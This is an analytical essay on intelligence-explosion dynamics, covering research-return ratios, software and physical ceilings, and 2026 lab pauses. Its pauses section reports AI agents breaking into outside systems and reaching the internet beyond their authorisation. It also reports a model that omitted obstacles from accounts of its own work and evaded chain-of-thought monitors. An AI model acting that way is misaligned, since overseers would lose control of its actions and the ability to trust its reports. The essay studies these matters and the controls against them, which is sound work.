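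Most of these calculations treat research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

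Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is its research output per unit of compute on them. In his model, a burst can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit research output. How much they limit it depends on how easily one research task can replace another, which is a different elasticity from Whitfill and Wu's. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour raises research output at most about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of them, the maximum is about 370-fold.

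If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more and more tasks. AI can do more kinds of work, but the number of AI researchers does not grow, and a fixed workforce cannot keep up as problems get harder.

Each condition becomes a ratio that has to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which human-only tasks shrink ÷ (0.39 × growth rate of research effort)

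The 0.39 is 1 minus the elasticity of 0.61. The efficiency ratio is the same idea as r, the returns to software research, but for the cost of running AI systems instead of training them.

Tadepalli combines four published estimates and finds that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. Doubling the total research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the pace.

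Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a list of all the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from how long people took on METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do until then. Because compute would be fixed in a burst, he counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth that he attributes to software. The resulting ratio is 3.45.

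He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence:

| | Best estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

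Three of the four estimates of efficiency growth lie between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth is about 9% a year. It comes from a study that separated algorithmic gains that depend on the scale of training from those that do not, and found that only a factor of about 2.6 of the nearly 7,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. Leaving out the fourth estimate and keeping the other weights in proportion raises the efficiency ratio to about 1.26. Using only the fourth estimate gives a ratio of 0.1 and no burst.

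Which of these is right depends on whether researchers with fixed compute could find only the gains that don't depend on scale. If so, there would be very little to sustain a burst. But like the sceptics' other evidence on scale, the pattern may only reflect what companies were paying for.

The largest gap in Tadepalli's model is that its compute runs AI researchers but not experiments. He says the model cannot show whether a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent a burst. His ratios concern whether AI labour can replace human labour. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate were right, research would stall for lack of experiments even with both ratios well above 1. Tadepalli includes compute for experiments in the growth of research effort only at the upper end of his range, and doing so lowers the efficiency ratio to 0.8.

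Another weakness is that Tadepalli's preferred estimate of the capability ratio, 3.45, is based on 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours. Including tasks as short as one hour would reduce the ratio to about 1.4.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to determine whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. Their calculation follows one pass through the loop.

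- Doubling the efficiency of software raises an AI system's score by about 4.5 points.
- Each extra point increases effective research effort by some percentage, because the better system does more of the research.
- Doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, if r is 1.

The loop sustains itself if 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which means each point must add about 15%, the threshold Cunningham and colleagues report. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to go about 15% faster with the newer model.

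The estimate of the actual figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and evidence of any speed-up from AI was inconclusive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point.

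At 9%, doubling the efficiency of software raises research effort by about 48%, but a self-sustaining loop needs 100%. Measured in doublings, each round of improvement is about 0.56 times the size of the one before. This ratio is the closest available estimate of k for AI research, and it is below the threshold of 1. To reach that threshold over those 16 points, the engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

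Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only people's own work, which is one part of research. If labour has a weight of one third, quadrupling it multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or around 3% a point.

Other uncertainties make a self-sustaining loop more likely. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the current figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold a year to tenfold when every part of the software is included. Using tenfold and leaving the rest unchanged makes r about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%.

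A different value for one disputed number could therefore change the conclusion that the loop is too weak today. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Expert forecasts made before most of this evidence appeared were cautious. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events of all kinds. The median specialist gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

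### What the laboratories report

Nearly all the evidence from inside the companies is self-reported, and most of it measures something other than the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Extra code does not necessarily mean better AI, and AI systems may write longer code. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding by AI shows how much the company values the help, but not how much faster the research went.

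Anthropic has also compared its researchers with its models on choosing the next step in a research project. Its models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This is evidence about judgement, the part of research that Lambert expects to remain a bottleneck.

Anthropic's most systematic measure is an index of how far AI has automated the company's research. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic sorted this work into 378 categories, rated how automated each one was, and weighted them by staff time. Anthropic put the share of work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings for individual tasks.

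Even a precise share would not determine the speedup. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went on as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if people spend much of the time they save checking Claude's work.

Surveys of how much AI raises individual productivity are known to be biased upward. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. METR had tested such beliefs in early 2025 with sixteen experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had saved them 20% of their time. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what people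 believed and what happened is still a reason to discount Anthropic's fourfold figure.

The choice of capability index also matters. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the abilities that help AI research, many of which involve tasks whose results a computer can check quickly. Those abilities could accelerate while broader ones did not, so a general index might miss the start of a burst. Coding measures might indicate a burst that had little effect outside AI research.

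### An experiment that could separate the views

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute for experiments, then compare the teams' progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

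Small changes in labour would reveal little about σ, however. With equal weights, doubling labour makes research 1.38 times as fast if σ is 0.7 and 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1, a difference too small for any realistic experiment to detect or any manager to guess. With a hundred times the labour, research would go 3.7 times as fast if σ is 0.7 and ten times as fast if σ is 1, which even a rough experiment could tell apart. Only AI labour makes an increase of that size affordable. The AI researchers would have to run on chips that the teams could not otherwise use for experiments, or the test would change compute as well as labour.

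OpenAI may already have come close to running this experiment by accident when it rapidly shifted research compute to AI coding. If it published how quickly its algorithms improved before and after the shift, and how its staff and experiment compute changed, outsiders could estimate σ much better than Whitfill and Wu could from 27 observations. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI for its own research.

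## How far off the ceilings are

If AI labour could make up for scarce compute, a burst would continue until it neared a ceiling. Physics gives fairly firm ceilings for chips and energy. The software ceiling matters most here, because a burst on fixed compute can only improve software, but most steps in estimating that ceiling are guesses.

### Software, measured from the brain

Forethought estimates the software ceiling in two stages, using the human brain as a reference point. It first compares the training of an AI that can do all AI research with a person's lifetime of learning. It then asks how much better a machine could learn than a brain.

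Both stages are measured in *operations*, single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Forethought puts a lifetime of human learning at about 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 30 years, that is 10¹⁵ a second, roughly the speed of one H100 chip. Forethought assumes that training the AI takes 10²⁸ operations, about four months' work for a million H100s at full speed. If this AI only matches a human expert, its training was 10,000 times less efficient than the expert's, so software could improve by four orders of magnitude just by matching the brain's efficiency. Forethought widens this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

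Both numbers are uncertain. The 10²⁴ depends on how much arithmetic it would take to imitate a brain cell, which nobody knows, and Forethought calls the whole comparison "a very toy calculation". A tenfold change in either number moves the ceiling by one order of magnitude. If the first AI able to automate research needed only 10²⁶ operations, it would be two orders of magnitude behind the brain instead of four, with less left to gain. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an earlier essay from the same group, used 10²⁹ for that AI, assuming that GPT-6, then unreleased, would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

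The second stage multiplies seven possible gains over the brain.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Far more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | Scaling rule for language models |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 | Hours a person spends in focused study |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | Guess |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | Guess |
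| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 | Guess from differences between people |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 | Guess |
| Copies that share thoughts directly, without language | 3 to 10 | Guess |
| All seven multiplied | about 7,000 to 90 trillion | |

The product spans 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected it had counted some gains twice, so it lowered the upper end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first stage gives the total of 6 to 16 that its simulation uses.

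### Testing the largest step

The first row of the table accounts for up to five of the 14 orders of magnitude. It comes from Chinchilla scaling, a rule that a language model learns most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per *parameter* (one of the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which play a similar role, and takes in about 10⁹ pieces of data if each second of a 30-year education counts as one. That is two million times less data per synapse than the most efficient amount under the rule. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI calculated that, if the rule held for brains, training could reach the same performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

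By the same rule, the smaller training run would use a network of about 500 million parameters and ten billion pieces of data. This implies that a network a third the size of GPT-2 would know as much as a human expert if it had the brain's learning algorithm, which is implausible. The calculation also depends on what counts as a piece of data. A second of sight and sound surely carries more than one fragment of a word, and if it carried a thousand times as much, the brain's data shortage would be 2,000-fold instead of 2-million-fold. Forethought accepts that a brain might follow a completely different rule.

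Some of the other rows overlap. Relevance and quality both describe how much a learner gets from an hour of study, and escaping the brain's constraints is hard to separate from finding a better algorithm. The last row concerns how well a team works together, which is not a gain in training efficiency. Today's AI systems already have some of these advantages. They train on far more text than anyone could read, and their learning methods can adjust a whole network at once, which a brain can't do. Forethought's first stage still puts the future AI 10,000 times behind the brain, so the estimate assumes that a machine could combine the brain's strengths with those of today's AI.

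Besides double counting, the top of the range is doubtful because reaching 14 orders of magnitude would require all seven gains to be at their highest at once. If the gains were independent and each was spread evenly on a log scale across its range, their product would nearly always fall between 6 and 12 orders of magnitude, which is narrower at both ends than the range from simple addition. Allowing for overlaps would lower both ends.

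Forethought reads the final figure as a limit on what software can do with a fixed amount of computation. With 10²⁸ operations, the best possible software would do as well as the first research-automating software could with 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴. The figure does not mean that someone could train a human-level expert with 10²⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10¹² operations, which would take an H100 a thousandth of a second. But the two largest inputs, the gap to the brain and the brain's shortage of data, both measure savings at a fixed level of ability, so Forethought has to assume that the savings at human level would be just as large far above it.

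Gains this large have little historical precedent. Forethought notes that Epoch AI found a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency for GPT-2 over three years, and no example of a much larger gain over any period. But Forethought also says that even the upper ends of its guesses for physical constraints and for the learning algorithm could be too low. The total in the earlier essay was 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. The later range has a midpoint of 11, so the midpoint fell by a factor of a hundred in six months.

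### The Landauer calculation

Chips have a better-understood limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has one. The lost disorder has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The minimum is

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees on that scale, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, which Davidson and colleagues round to 3 × 10²⁰.

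They then convert erasures to operations. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and gives out one, so at least eight bits disappear. They allow ten, to cover intermediate steps:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

They put today's chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

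The result depends on comparing the limit and the chip at the same precision. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so an 8-bit operation should use about a quarter as much energy as a 16-bit one. Comparing the 8-bit limit with an H100's 16-bit performance, about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, would give a gap of more than seven orders of magnitude.

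Choosing a different unit can change the answer far more. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, reports that today's logic gates use between a thousand and a million times Landauer's minimum energy each time they switch. It puts the gap at a factor of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ per token, the fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. Much of this gap comes from the trillion or so operations behind each token. Reducing their number would be a software gain, so adding the per-token figure to a software ceiling would count that gain twice.

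### What ordinary chips could reach

The Landauer limit is far beyond what today's kind of chip could achieve. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the energy-efficiency limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors. Erdil and Besiroglu are also the sceptics who expect compute to hold a burst back.

Random heat could flip a bit held by an energy barrier only as high as Landauer's minimum, so reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more energy. Switching one transistor would then take between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A 4-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors in a very lean circuit, and up to 3,000 with control circuits and other overheads.

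Wires probably use more energy than transistors in modern chips. Each signal has to charge a wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. Over the past 15 years, chipmakers have barely reduced the charge that a given length of wire holds, so savings have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. Dropping from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy about twelvefold, but at very low voltages transistors leak too much current to work reliably.

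Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the range for each quantity. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. This is 207 times as efficient as an H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. It would also be about six times as efficient as the brain, if the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts.

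Their work also shows how hard it would be to gain the full 6.5 orders of magnitude. Even the most efficient circuit they consider uses about a hundred times more energy per 8-bit operation than Davidson and colleagues' limit, partly because it must erase only ten bits but switches many more transistors than that, and partly because it needs extra energy to be reliable. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out that a machine can reach Landauer's minimum only by staying in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits of this kind "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

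The limit could also be too low. Landauer's principle applies only to steps that lose information. A *reversible* computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy than the minimum for erasure. Ho and colleagues exclude these designs because building them would require a fundamental change in how engineers make chips.

The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, it would take about 21 years to reach the nearer ceiling, a 207-fold gain, and about 58 years to reach the farther one, a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude.

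A burst on fixed compute could only use its existing chips more fully. *Photons = Tokens* cites a finding that clusters of AI chips reach only 45 to 55% of their theoretical speed, so perfect software would roughly double their speed. Slow memory is one obstacle. If a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations a second but its memory delivers only three trillion bytes a second, a program that does 100 operations on each byte will run at 30% of full speed, because the chip spends the rest of its time waiting for data. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a paper on chips for robots, uses this standard calculation to show when faster arithmetic would not speed up a program.

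### Energy on Earth and from the Sun

Davidson and colleagues treat energy as the limit on how many chips the world could run. Data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3%. They suggest that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude.

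The factor of 3,000 is very generous. People use about 20 terawatts from all sources, so 3,000 times as much would be a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Ordinary solar panels convert about a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity, so they couldn't supply this much even if they covered every continent and ocean. Supplying a tenth of it would still require covering roughly a third of the Earth's surface, and would lower the ceiling by one order of magnitude. Waste heat might impose a limit sooner. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) stresses that more computation uses more energy and so produces more heat. Solar power would add less heat than nuclear reactors, because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the planet anyway.

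Capturing the Sun's whole output would give another nine orders of magnitude, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. Collecting it all would require structures all the way around the Sun.

Davidson and colleagues' earlier software midpoint of 13 orders of magnitude gives a total of 19 for software and chip technology together. Including energy on Earth raises the total to 24, and including the energy of the whole Sun raises it to 33. Forethought's later software estimate would lower each total by two.

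### Ceilings below the limits of intelligence

Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling, most of them lower than the limits of physics. The highest is the limit of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Resources set another ceiling. Our star is only one of about 200 billion in the galaxy, but expansion beyond it would be slow, and the volume within reach would grow at most with the cube of the time elapsed. A civilisation that had expanded for 1,000 years would need another 260 to double its volume.

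Two of the ceilings come from the type of technology. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, as in the gap between Ho and colleagues' factor of 207 and the factor of three million at Landauer's limit. Similarly, the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of program on the same chips. Forethought's estimate goes beyond this second ceiling, since it includes the possibility that AI will write knowledge directly into its successors instead of training them. The fifth kind of ceiling is a shortage of training data.

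Ord's last kind of limit is built into the AI that starts the process. An AI that improved itself through small steps could get stuck where no small step would help. This is presumably why evolution never corrected a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it began.

An intelligence explosion that hits a ceiling below the limits of intelligence could produce a system much less capable than the all-knowing or perfectly rational one people sometimes picture. Ord notes that they picture this because they assume the explosion would stop only at those limits. Two explosions might also end at different levels, so a company that started later with a better design could end up ahead.

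### Why growth cannot reach infinity

A small example shows why growth cannot reach infinity, as Ord found, unless the generation time falls towards zero.

Suppose an AI's ability is A, and each round of improvement adds A² to it. If A starts at 2 and each round takes a month, it grows like this:

| Month | Ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 42 |
| 3 | 1,806 |
| 4 | 3,263,442 |
| 5 | about 10.7 trillion |

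This growth is far faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds have finished and each has added a finite amount. In the usual continuous version, improvements feed back instantly instead of in rounds, so dA/dt = A², with t in months. The solution is A = 1 ÷ (½ − t), which becomes infinite after half a month, before the first monthly round would have finished.

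Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a general rule for the continuous case. If ability I grows at least as fast as a × Iᵖ, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than

T = I₀^(1−p) ÷ (a × (p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting value. With p = 2, a = 1 and I₀ = 2, this gives the same half month. They add that limits on power, memory and bandwidth cap how fast an AI can improve, and that such caps can be enough to rule out infinity.

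Now suppose each round adds only 1 to A, but the first takes half a month, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. These times add up to one month, so infinitely many rounds finish within the month and A passes every finite number. A reaches infinity here because the rounds keep getting shorter. It never does in the table, despite the enormous gains there.

Under Ord's theorem, growth reaches infinity by a certain date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Rounds that shrink too slowly fail the first condition. If they take 1 month, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit, because the third and fourth together take more than half a month, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. The total grows so slowly, though, that the first million rounds take just over 14 months.

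Generation time is therefore a better guide than doubling time. In the table, the doubling time falls from about 19 days in the first month to less than a day and a half in the fifth. Someone watching only the doubling time might expect growth to become infinite soon, although each round still takes a month. Ord suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

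Growth can be enormous even with a fixed minimum generation time. If each round takes one day and improves software by 10%, a year of rounds improves it by about 15 orders of magnitude. At that rate, software would reach a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away in less than nine months. However, in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the "probably".

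### What a higher ceiling changes

The height of the ceiling matters a lot in some versions of Forethought's software model and very little in others. The table shows how much AI progress the first year of a burst would bring, measured in years of progress at the recent rate, for different ceilings and starting values of r. The other inputs are at their medians.

| r at the start | Ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away | 11 away | 16 away |
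|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 2.4 | 5.8 years | 10.3 years | 14.7 years |

In the top row, progress slows from the start and the ceiling hardly matters. In the bottom row, software nearly reaches each ceiling within the year, so the ceiling largely decides the result. In the middle row, raising the ceiling by ten orders of magnitude adds less than two years of progress.

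Even that effect arises partly because r falls steadily in the model, and a more distant ceiling slows that fall from the first day. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was close to the ceiling, a burst would reach any of the three ceilings within the year.

It is also unclear how much capability an order of magnitude would add so far beyond today's systems. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per doubling of efficiency, 11 orders of magnitude would add about 165 points, ten times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But Ord warns that a measure can grow without limit while the ability behind it hardly changes. An AI that makes one mistake in a million tasks completes, on average, 10,000 times as many tasks between mistakes as one that makes one in 100, but its success rate is less than one percentage point higher (99.9999% compared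 with 99%).

A ceiling this far away limits a burst only as the amount of uranium limited the Hiroshima explosion, by setting a maximum that it never came close to. In the median run of Forethought's model, software is still about 50,000 times below its ceiling after nearly three years, so a forecast based on the ceiling alone would be too high by that factor.

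## Whether a burst would be cut off before it reached a ceiling

The growth models estimate how far AI research could go without interruption. Forethought's simulation assumes that nobody pauses for safety checks, and its estimates for the chip loops leave out regulation and war. But a feedback burst might do enough damage, or cause enough alarm, to stop while most of the possible improvements were still undiscovered, much as a fission explosion ends by blowing its fuel apart. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their most advanced work on safety grounds, which gives a little evidence on how such interruptions begin and how long they last.

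### Damage from the burst and decisions to stop it

A burst could end through its own effects, without anyone deciding to end it. If AI systems did most of a company's research, a serious accident might ruin months of code or experimental results. Researchers might stop trusting the systems and go back to checking each step themselves, making people the bottleneck again. Rapid automation might also bankrupt some of the customers whose payments buy the chips. In each case the harm grows with the burst, as heat does in a reactor pulse, and would slow the research.

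A deliberate shutdown is more like pushing control rods into a reactor, because a company or government decides to stop and can do so before any harm has occurred. Physicists can calculate when heat will end a pulse, but they would have to know what the operator is thinking to predict when the rods will go in.

The two kinds of stop overlap, because harm often leads someone to halt the research. Both of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which its AI agents did something they should not have. Anthropic says its delay in November did not follow such an incident.

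A loss of trust may already have begun on a small scale. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November, says the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when describing its own work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also quotes a finding that the model was better in some tests at evading checks on its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

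Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company that used all its chips to run monitored AI researchers could run about 17% fewer of them than it could without monitoring, a loss of a quarter of a doubling. That would barely slow a burst, unless the need for monitoring grew much faster than the models' abilities.

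### What the companies stopped

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code and reviewed the other work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller ones continued.

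A second halt came in September, after a model in training got limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says training resumed on 1 October, with no internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the suspension lasted 11 days, but Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), dates the decision to pause to 25 September, which would make it six. The 11-day count may start from the incident itself.

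In the same month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) and better protection for the model against theft. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

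| Company | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training under tighter security |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days | Training without internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra, released 17 November |
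| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next leading model | At least six weeks | Start planned for January 2027 |

None of these was a complete stop. Smaller research projects at Anthropic are continuing and will make up for only part of the delay. Shelving a release affects a feedback burst even less, because the loop runs on the work that AI systems do inside the company, which can use a model for research without selling it.

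### Progress over the same months

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, within weeks of announcing the summer pause. Less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it has released at the "High" level of its own scale for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's measure of how much of its research Claude leads also rose steeply between February and August, although Anthropic, like OpenAI, spent part of the summer dealing with security incidents.

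Unreleased models appear to be further ahead. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) says that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking program Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof.

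The pauses had no obvious effect on what the companies produced. This is only weak evidence that they had no effect, because models released in the autumn relied on research from before the pauses, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model is two weeks late. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the September pause did real harm to its competitive position.

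Counting both training pauses as complete stops gives a rough upper figure for the lost time. Using the longer count for September, the pauses took up about 25 of the 138 days between mid-July and the end of November, or 18%. If a burst lost the same share of its time, a year's progress would take just under 15 months.

These pauses also interrupted something weaker than a burst. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. It is harder to say how a company would behave if stopping for a week meant giving up a large gain.

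### Reasons to expect more and longer stops

Interruptions may become more common as models improve. OpenAI paused training twice in about three months and told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If the evidence needed to pass these reviews became harder to gather with each generation, for example because models got better at evading monitoring, the reviews would slow the burst more as it went on.

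Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources for the claim that the gap between the models' power and people's control over them is widening. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which covers the same report, some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

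Executives have asked for limits too. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. In his November essay Amodei asked for federal law, arguing that voluntary steps could not ensure that every company complied. The longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes his most relevant proposal, which would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Regulators could extend the wait. Amodei compares such a rule to a reactor's control rods.

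In the terms of Ord's analysis, a waiting period sets a minimum generation time. If every software gain in the median run of Forethought's model had to wait 90 days before AI researchers could benefit from it, software would double about 18 times in the first year instead of 35. With a 60-day wait, it would double about 21 times. Even with the 90-day wait, software would improve four or five times as fast as before the burst. The waiting period would limit the burst's speed but not its final size.

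Under Pachocki's proposal, which Altman supports, companies would agree not to pass a common threshold until they could monitor and understand their models better, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. One possible measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Pachocki has not said where the first threshold should be or when it should apply. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a similar limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which companies could raise as safety methods improved.

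Such a cap would be an artificial ceiling far below any physical one, but it might miss much of a burst. Exame points out that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier, and that different companies calculate perplexity on different data. If a company halved the compute needed to run a model, it could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips without changing the model's perplexity. Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness if it covers only models that are much more capable, because copies of an old model that need less compute would be exempt.

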